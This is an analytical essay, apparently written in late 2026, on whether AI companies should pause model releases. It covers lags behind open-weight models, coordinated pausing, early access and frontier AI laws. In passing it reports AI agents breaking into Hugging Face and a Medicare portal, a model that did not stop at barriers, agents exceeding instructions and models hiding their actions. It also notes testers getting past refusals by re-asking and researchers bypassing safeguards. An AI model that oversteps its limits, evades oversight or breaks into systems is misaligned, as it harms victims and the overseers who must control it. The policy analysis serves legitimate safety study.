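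Inertia also weakens the argument for gradual release. If institutions take years to change, they cannot adapt to each model when a new one comes out every three months. They may come to depend on a model before they have set any rules, which was Harris and Raskin's worry about entanglement. A release pause would not solve this by itself, since a parliament can more easily ignore a model it has never seen. The pause would help only if governments learned enough about the withheld model to prepare for it.

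### Are early mistakes cheaper?

Early mistakes have mostly done less harm than later ones. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney embarrassed the company and upset some users, whereas by 2026 an AI agent's mistake could be a break-in at a government portal. The worst likely outcomes in 2023 were fairly mild, which was a good reason to release chatbots then. But as the potential harm grows, each new release needs more caution than the last. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI.

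Lessons learned early, when mistakes do little harm, are valuable only if they still apply later. OpenAI's experience with earlier models suggested that a model would stop when it met a barrier, but the long-running model did not. The company had warned in 2025 that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said models had become capable enough to force the company to think about safety and security, which he called a completely new situation and a huge cultural change, 凤凰网 reported. Several years of releasing weaker models had evidently not fully prepared OpenAI for the stronger ones.

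### Does a pause store up a larger jump?

If a company keeps developing models without releasing them, the gap between its best model and the best public one grows. When releases resume, the public may face several years' worth of surprises at once. OpenAI made a related point about computing power in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It preferred slower progress, with less unused hardware available to accelerate it, because that would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

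Suppose, for illustration, that capability by some measure doubles every four months. After *t* months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/4).

- With a release every three months, each new model is 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 times as capable as the last.
- After a year without releases, the next model is 2^(12/4) = 8 times as capable as the last one the public saw.

Four quarterly releases would also produce an eightfold gain, so the public would end the year with the same model either way. But with quarterly releases, people would already have used three intermediate models and had the chance to find faults in each. If capability doubled only once a year, the jump after a year's pause would be twofold, and this objection to a pause would be much weaker. An eightfold gain on a test also does not necessarily make a model eight times as dangerous. It might make no practical difference, or it might enable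 the model to carry out an attack unaided.

The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. A company could release its stored models in order. If it had finished one every three months and then released one a month, each would still be about 1.7 times as capable as the last, and the public would nearly catch up after five releases. People would have one month to adjust to each model instead of three. The company could instead hold every model for a year after finishing it. After the first year or so, releases would again come every three months in steps of 1.7 times, though the company would always have a model eight times as capable as the newest public one. The large jump happens only if the company skips the models in between, which it would be tempted to do because customers want the best one.

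Delays so far have been short. Anthropic released a public model in the class of Mythos Preview after nine weeks, a gain of about 1.4 times at the assumed rate. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause of a year or more than against anything companies have done. Patel's proposal for mandatory public deployment is one response to the objection, and slower development would be another.

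### Users as test subjects

Even if public use is informative, the users who provide the information may not have agreed to do so, unlike volunteers in a drug trial. Bing's early users at least knew they were trying a preview. Most GPT-4o users had no such warning when the model changed, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it.

In an October 2026 interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He expected people to do far more good than harm with AI, and thought that shutting them out would deny them control over their future. He may be right that the total good would outweigh the harm, but the benefits often go to different people from those who are harmed. In medical research, a large benefit to others doesn't usually excuse a researcher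 from asking a patient's permission.

Companies could do much more to get users' consent without giving up what they learn from public use. They could announce every significant change and let people keep the older version for a while. OpenAI's opt-in trial phase is a step toward this, although the volunteers will probably be enthusiasts, who may be less vulnerable than the people a flattering model harms most. Third parties, such as patients whose hospital is hacked with a model they have never used, can't opt in, so the case for exposing them has to rest on keeping their risk low. A release pause does not obtain their consent to internal use either.

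### Harms that cannot be undone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, rejects learning from use for the most serious risks. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. A developer cannot correct its procedures after such a mistake. OpenAI partly agrees, and in *Hello World* it repeats its view that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them.

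MIRI's argument applies to building such a system as well as releasing it, so a release pause alone would not address it. The argument does not count against learning from public use of models too weak to cause a catastrophe. The difficult cases are in between, where a developer does not know how much harm a model could do.

### How much can staged release teach?

For these cases, staged release may provide much of the learning with less exposure. In 2025, OpenAI described its release of GPT-2 as a product of its older, more cautious thinking. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who was closely involved in that release, disagreed, saying it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Fortune, 2025). Outside partners studied GPT-2 before its full release, which supports his view.

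Staged release works less well for harms that appear only at a large scale. It also requires early users to resemble later ones in the ways relevant to the harm. For example, security professionals can tell a company whether its model finds software flaws, but not whether it encourages delusions.

The best way to learn therefore depends on the harm:

| Harm | How soon would use reveal it? | Can the developer reverse it? | Where to learn about it |
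|---|---|---|---|
| Strange, flattering or wrong answers | Often within days | Mostly, by restoring an older version | Staged public use |
| Emotional dependence | Slowly, and perhaps not from ratings | Only in part | Staged public use, with studies of users over time |
| Ordinary scams and spam | Fairly soon | It can ban accounts, but victims may not recover their money | Monitored public use |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Soon, if someone monitors whole tasks | Sometimes | Long, realistic tests, then limited staff use |
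| Help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack | Perhaps only after the attack | No | Expert tests before release |
| A model that deliberately hides what it is doing | Perhaps never | Perhaps not | Controlled experiments before staff use |

Altman draws a similar line when he says that people should accept "bounded risks" but not catastrophic ones. But one model can pose both kinds. A company can release a version whose most dangerous abilities are blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and learn about everyday faults from the public while vetted users work with those abilities. Public use also tests the blocks, as it did when Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's, but attackers can look for the same gaps.

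## How do rivals and unequal access change what a release pause achieves?

A company that withholds a dangerous model protects people from misuse only while attackers can't get something comparable elsewhere. The protection therefore lasts as long as the pause or the nearest rival's lag, whichever is shorter. If the company pauses release for twelve months and that rival is six months behind, the pause gives about six months of protection. For the remaining six months, customers go without the company's model while attackers use the rival's.

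An attacker gains much less from a well-guarded model on a rival's servers than from open weights. The most useful guide to how long a release pause can prevent misuse is therefore how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lag behind the frontier. Rivals matter less when a company withholds a model to protect customers from its faults. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers avoided that model's faults regardless of what other companies were selling.

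### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind closed models by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). This measure counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. In this case, that model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The result depends on the date, because the gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and grew by a day every day after that.

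Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. This standard was generous, since an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

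Hacking ability is a better guide to misuse risk than general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and then had them attack simulated computer networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July, the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Lyptus Research, in a study reported by The Decoder, compared models by how long the hacking tasks they could complete would take a person.

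AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Estimates of China's overall position are rougher. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a wide range in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

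| Estimate | Comparison with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, general ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
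| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, 2026 | Open models, length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | About 5 months between releases |
| Huxiu, September 2026 | Chinese AI in general | 3 to 12 months |

Most of the estimates fall between three and seven months, so a twelve-month release pause would probably outlast its protection against misuse. But nearly all of them count from the day a closed model went on sale, while a release pause begins when the company finishes the model, which is usually earlier. If a company finished a model two months before selling it, and a rival matched it four months after it went on sale, the rival was six months behind. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release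 their best models.

Mythos Preview is the best test of these figures. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and about seven months later a model that anyone could download matched its successor, Mythos 5, at hacking. Anthropic has released these models to the public only with safeguards. Even if it had withheld that version too, attackers would probably have had a comparable model without safeguards by November or soon afterwards.

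A large gap in test scores can close quickly. In July, the previous Kimi model scored 32.2% on cybersecurity tests, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Four months later, Moonshot had published a model that matched the best closed models from June, though on different tests.

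Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability when its weights came out, but about five months behind at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, so it may have widened this gap on purpose. A rival that takes such precautions makes the protection from a release pause last longer, but the pausing company can't count on rivals doing this.

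Cost is unlikely to stop attackers for long. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again. An attacker who wants to run a model at home has to wait longer, but probably not much longer. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

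### Does withholding a model slow rivals down?

A rival's lag limits how long a release pause can protect, but the pause can also lengthen that lag. A rival that distills a stronger model usually collects its answers through the API, which it can't do while the model is unreleased. If this lengthened a rival's lag from six months to nine, a twelve-month pause would give nine months of protection.

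Nobody has shown how large this effect is. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. But export controls on chips also contributed, so we could not tell from a longer lag how much of it was due to the crackdown.

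The Mythos case is also inconclusive. Fable 5, the guarded version, was on public sale for months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so rivals could have trained on its answers. A company may also undermine its own pause by using the withheld model to train a cheaper one for the public, because rivals could then learn some of the stronger model's abilities from the cheaper one.

### What does the lost revenue pay for?

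A company that withholds its best model loses revenue that would have helped pay for safety staff, monitoring and training its next model. Rivals also lose the chance to copy the withheld model's answers, so a release pause can slow both sides. The effect on the company's lead depends on which side is slowed more. Suppose the company is six months ahead. If the pause delays its rivals by two months and its own next model by one, its lead grows to seven months. If the pause delays rivals by one month and the company by two, the lead shrinks to five.

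The financial pressure was strong in 2026 because both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. In early September, OpenAI was planning a broad release of Astra, but at first only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. Restricting only those abilities probably costs much less revenue than withholding the whole model.

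Patel expects the financial incentive to reverse. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and public relations. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work slows research. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first may decide that selling its current best model isn't worth the trouble. In that case, a release pause would speed up development by freeing staff and computing power.

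There is little evidence on how a release pause affects safety spending. Anthropic doubled its safeguards team while Mythos Preview was restricted, so a short pause doesn't have to reduce the safety budget, at least at a company with other models to sell. A long pause might still reduce it. The objection that a pause cuts revenue needed for safety work also assumes that the company would spend that revenue on safety, when it could just as well spend it on capability.

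### Coordinated pausing

Rivals would be less of a problem if they paused together. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a GovAI paper, proposed a scheme for this with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
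4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

This goes well beyond a release pause because it stops training, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and delays publishing related research. Participants would also have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models. A milder scheme could use the same five steps but pause only release.

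Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who checks that developers comply? | Who decides when they resume? | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; the public applies pressure and employees may speak out | Each developer | A company can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, who can claim contractual penalties | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
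| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | It may need a new law |

They thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both desirable and achievable. In 2023, only one organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), seemed able to fill that role. By late 2026, four outside organisations were preparing to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, so finding a capable auditor should be easier. Persuading companies to obey an auditor is harder, because a pause could cost them billions of dollars.

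Antitrust law is a serious obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors that limit what customers can buy, and a joint promise not to release a product looks like one. Alaga and Schuett left the legal analysis to specialists but suggested two ways around the problem. Each company could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Or governments could grant an exemption, as they have in other industries. Separate agreements may not be enough, since competition authorities sometimes treat coordination through an intermediary as collusion.

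Outsiders can fairly easily check that a company has not released a model, because they can see what it sells, but checking whether it should have paused is much harder. A developer could skip a test, choose an easy one, or claim that its model isn't similar enough to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett left the definition of "similar" open. They suggested whistleblower programmes and an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff. They also warned that if several auditors are used, companies that have fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

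The scheme also has to include the rivals capable of catching up. An agreement among the leading American companies would stop them from undercutting one another, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai. Protection against misuse would still end when the best Chinese open-weight model caught up, unless governments reached an agreement covering both countries.

### Who gets early access?

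A release pause with limited access gives some people a head start. For defenders, this is the main benefit. AISI describes the time open models take to catch up as a period when people with access to the best closed models can prepare. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months left to prepare. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the companies expected attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure.

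Companies tend to choose large organisations as early users, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. This makes sense because a repair to a widely used browser protects millions of people, and a large company is better able to keep the model secure. But a small hospital benefits only if its suppliers fix their software and the hospital installs the fixes.

Getting a security fix to users can take a long time, and attackers can use the delay. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before they deliver the update, so anyone who studies the code can work out the flaw. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An organisation with early access can therefore expose slower organisations to attack by repairing its own software, unless updates reach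 everyone quickly.

Defenders left out of an access scheme may have to rely on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face couldn't use the model behind most of the attack.

### The cost of delayed benefits

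Some of the people who lose from a release pause will never know it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would help scientists develop a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a six-month pause delayed the treatment by six months, about 5,000 people would die who could have lived. To save more lives than that by preventing a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the pause would have to reduce the chance of the catastrophe by more than half a percentage point:

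5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5%

This probably overstates the harm of most pauses. Rivals reduce both the protection a pause offers and the progress it delays. If a rival releases a comparable model after five months, patients do not lose a full year of progress to a twelve-month pause. Scientists can also do much of their work with older models, and the developer can give some of them limited access, as OpenAI does with Rosalind. But limited access works best for uses the developer has thought of, and a doctor or engineer with an unusual idea may never apply.

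Outside researchers also lose the chance to examine the model, and API access only partly makes up for that. AISI points out that some safety research, including its own, requires the weights. Open weights also let researchers keep their data private and work with a version that the developer can't change or withdraw. A release pause removes these advantages only if the company would otherwise have published the weights.

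People in poorer countries are unlikely to be among the first to get a restricted American model, but they can use Chinese models instead. According to the think tank report on Huxiu, these cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its American authors worry that users will come to depend on Chinese models as the models spread into manufacturing, energy and cars. The Chinese editors who published the translation consider this view hawkish and present the same spread as a way to narrow the digital divide.

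A long release pause by American companies would probably push more users towards Chinese models. This may be good for people in poorer countries, since a cheap model a few months behind is often more useful to them than a better one they can't afford. It is worse for safety if the cheap model has weaker safeguards.

### Who holds the strongest models?

A company that withholds a model from everyone else can still use it to write software, find security flaws and plan its business. Patel worries that a release pause would therefore concentrate power inside the leading company. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. This can happen without longer release delays. If capability doubles every six months, a model three months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the best public one. If faster research cuts the doubling time to two months, a model with the same lead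 is about 2.8 times as capable.

Governments can gain power in the same way. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was already deciding which companies could use some new models. A government that controls access can keep a dangerous model from criminals, but it can also reward its allies or reserve the model's best abilities for its own intelligence agencies.

The clearest example so far concerns knowledge that a model produced. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had each discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, users have to replace the affected methods rather than patch software. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer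 US standards, meant to resist quantum computers, do not share the flaws.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, and not named the affected algorithms. Both now plan to move to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

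Everyone else had to act on much less information. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA described the findings as a serious danger to systems that guard sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

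The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. This is fair, but the secrecy was probably justified at first, because publishing the details would have helped attackers before anyone could respond. The public also received the most useful advice, to move to the new standards quickly. A bank can do that without knowing which algorithm is weak, although it can't tell which systems to replace first.

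A greater worry is that the first government to know about the weaknesses could also exploit them. The NSA protects American networks, but it also collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking codes. A hospital in Kenya or a ministry in Brazil has to trust that American officials and two American companies will put its security ahead of intelligence collection. Nothing published suggests that anyone has abused the knowledge, but outsiders have no way to check.

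The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Open models trail public closed models by about three to seven months, and unreleased models by longer. This lag is only a rough guide, because ability at cryptographic research may not follow the same pattern. But a foreign developer could plausibly make similar discoveries before most organisations have replaced their systems.

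A release pause would not have prevented this inequality, because neither company had released the models involved. Releasing the models immediately would not have been a good solution either, because attackers could have used them to look for the same weaknesses.

### Does spreading power require public release?

Open access can spread dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. During what people called "Black October", security researchers disclosed a wave of serious flaws, which led Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, to reconsider their cyber risks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026),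 he treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he also takes the strain on security teams as a sign that defenders were responding.

Whether wide access makes power more equal depends on what the model is good at. Wide access reduces the advantage of those who already have power if the model mostly helps people learn or write and repair software. But if one person can use it to shut down a hospital, wide access gives that person power over thousands of others.

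Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards, and he does not ask for open weights. He thinks public models could refuse to help with frontier AI research. He argues that if a company can't trust its monitoring enough to let the public use a model, it certainly can't trust the model to build its successor. He thinks the problems a company must solve for public use are a subset of those it must solve for internal AI research.

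This is partly right, because monitors that miss a model's help with a biological weapon might also miss sabotage of the next model's training. But some members of the public will spend weeks trying to trick a model into helping them, and few of the company's researchers will. A model that behaves well but is easy to trick would therefore be safer with trusted staff than with the public. Patel's rule would keep such a model out of AI research until its safeguards were good enough for public release. That delay might be useful, but it would not be necessary for oversight.

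Outsiders can oversee a model before it is released to the public. A company could tell a regulator how capable its best internal model is, let independent testers examine it, and keep records of who uses it and for what. The kind of auditor Alaga and Schuett propose could oversee several companies in this way. In the cryptography case, a panel with members from several countries could have checked the findings and judged whether the disclosure plan was fair, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

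Such oversight addresses abuse of power better than unequal benefits. An inspector may stop a company from using a secret model to spy on its competitors, but patients, small businesses and researchers would still not have access to the model. To help them, the company has to widen access as its safeguards improve, and someone outside the company should probably have a say in who gets access next.

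## Do laws cover only public release, or internal use too?

The main frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly apply when a company releases a model, but they also impose some lighter duties on internal use. None requires a company to get approval before releasing a model or using it internally. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed requiring approval before release and government tests before internal use.

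### When should a legal duty begin?

Most product law takes effect when a product goes on sale. A carmaker may build a prototype with bad brakes and drive it on a private track, as long as it doesn't sell the car. This is convenient for regulators because a sale is easy to see and has a definite date, and it leaves engineers free to experiment. But it assumes that unsold products pose little danger to outsiders. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a duty that began at release would not have applied to it.

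A legal duty can instead begin when a company develops, tests or uses a product. A drug company, for example, must give the FDA its trial protocols before it tests a new drug on people. Such a rule is harder to write for AI. Kwon and Casper note that a model can pass gradually from an experiment to a tool the company relies on, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. A rule that covered every internal use would also cover thousands of harmless experiments.

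A law can also apply before release but be hard to enforce until then. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, developers would have to give the Department of Energy a model's code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they had released it. But the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying covers only models that leave the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the disclosure rule for years with an internal model, and the government would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

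### What counts as deployment?

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts in 2025 and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use. But they were looking for readings the wording would permit, and a court might prefer a narrower one.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party. They deal with internal use in separate clauses, so "deployment" in these laws is unlikely to include it. Limited access would probably still count as deployment. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, for instance, were third parties who used Mythos Preview on their own software. A company that offers a model only to selected customers would therefore still have to publish the transparency report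 that both laws require before deployment.

The EU's AI Act covers internal use less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. However, one of the recitals, which guide how courts read the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the developer's own use. So if a company connects an unreleased model to its tools and uses the resulting system in the EU, the duties probably apply.

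The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this should not cover a model that speeds up commercial AI development. Nobody has tested these readings in court. A company that let only its staff in California use the model might also argue that it had not put it into service in the EU.

### The laws compared

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
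|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main trigger | Placing a model on the market | Making a new frontier model available to a third party | The same as in California |
| Power to stop a release | No advance approval, but the European Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | Apparently none |
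| Internal use | Probably covered, but detailed model reports are due only at market entry | Risk reviews before "extensive" use and confidential summaries every quarter | The same as in California, plus registration of developers |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
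| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban seems to have been dropped from the final law. Kwon and Casper describe the final law's provisions on deployment and internal use as nearly identical to California's, which rely on disclosure, and they mention no power to stop a release.

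Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two state laws, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU, but only $1 million for a first violation in California or New York. A company could easily earn more than $1 million by releasing a model a day early. The state laws probably influence large companies more through publicity and the risk of further regulation than through fines.

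### How much do the internal rules reveal?

The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people and software overseeing it. Developers must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" internally. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter.

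Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company depends on the results. One remedy Kwon and Casper discuss is to start the duty when a model does work the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the risk well, but a regulator would have to trust the company's description of how it uses the model. Another is to start the duty once the company has used a fixed amount of computing power running the model. That is easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless heavy use and miss a dangerous task that needs little computation.

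A quarter is also a long time for a model that changes daily. Suppose a company improves an internal model by 1% on each of 60 working days. By the end of the quarter, the model will be about 1.8 times as capable, although no single change looked important. The company sets the criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's code of practice has a similar weakness, because it requires a fresh assessment only when the developer judges that a change has undermined its earlier safety argument.

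The biggest difficulty is that regulators have to take most of this on trust. The quarterly reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and neither California nor New York can independently check them. New York requires developers to register every two years, but the registration doesn't identify the models they run. For models used only internally, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Illinois's audits could do more than any of these measures, provided the auditors can examine internal models as well as documents.

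Incident reports reach regulators only after something has gone wrong, and the rules may miss serious cases. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. A 15-day reporting deadline starting that day would have expired two weeks before the company told the Australian agency. However, California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so an agent reading non-public statistics might not qualify. The report would also have gone to California rather than to the victim.

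Employees may notice dangers that regulators cannot. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law has no equivalent. These protections help only if an employee recognises the danger and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

### The case for rules behind closed doors

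After the incidents of summer 2026, several groups asked for stronger rules on internal models. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (October 2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) cited Toh two days later and made the argument in more detail in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. They argue that the harm came from badly designed experiments, before any third party had access to the models, rather than from companies selling models without adequate safeguards. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research, which would make AI laboratories somewhat more like biological ones. They slightly overstate the point in writing that the models involved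 had not been released, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. But a rule on releasing Sol would not have controlled how OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards, so the exception arguably helps their case.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies. They also wanted more independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and they wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress. They welcomed the companies' voluntary openness but noted that the companies decided how far it went.

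### Licensing without a statute

The US government already influences releases, though Congress has not passed a licensing law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and security on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lawfare describes the order's main provision on new models as conspicuously hands-off. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give officials and trusted partners early access to find and patch vulnerabilities before the public release. The NSA would run classified tests to determine which models were covered.

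The order expressly created no licensing system, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any such system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Ball and Frazier (2026) had made a similar point in *Kicking the Tires* in May and proposed voluntary testing instead.

Ten days after the order, however, the administration used export controls, a separate power, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

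The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The White House at least partly disputes this. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Both accounts can be true, because officials do not need to issue formal approvals to have this effect if a company has just watched them force a competitor's product off the market.

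The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic questions that were still unanswered, including which models the framework covered and who could read it. The framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not limit a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public.

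A newer agreement covers more of what companies do internally. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

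### Three proposals in Congress

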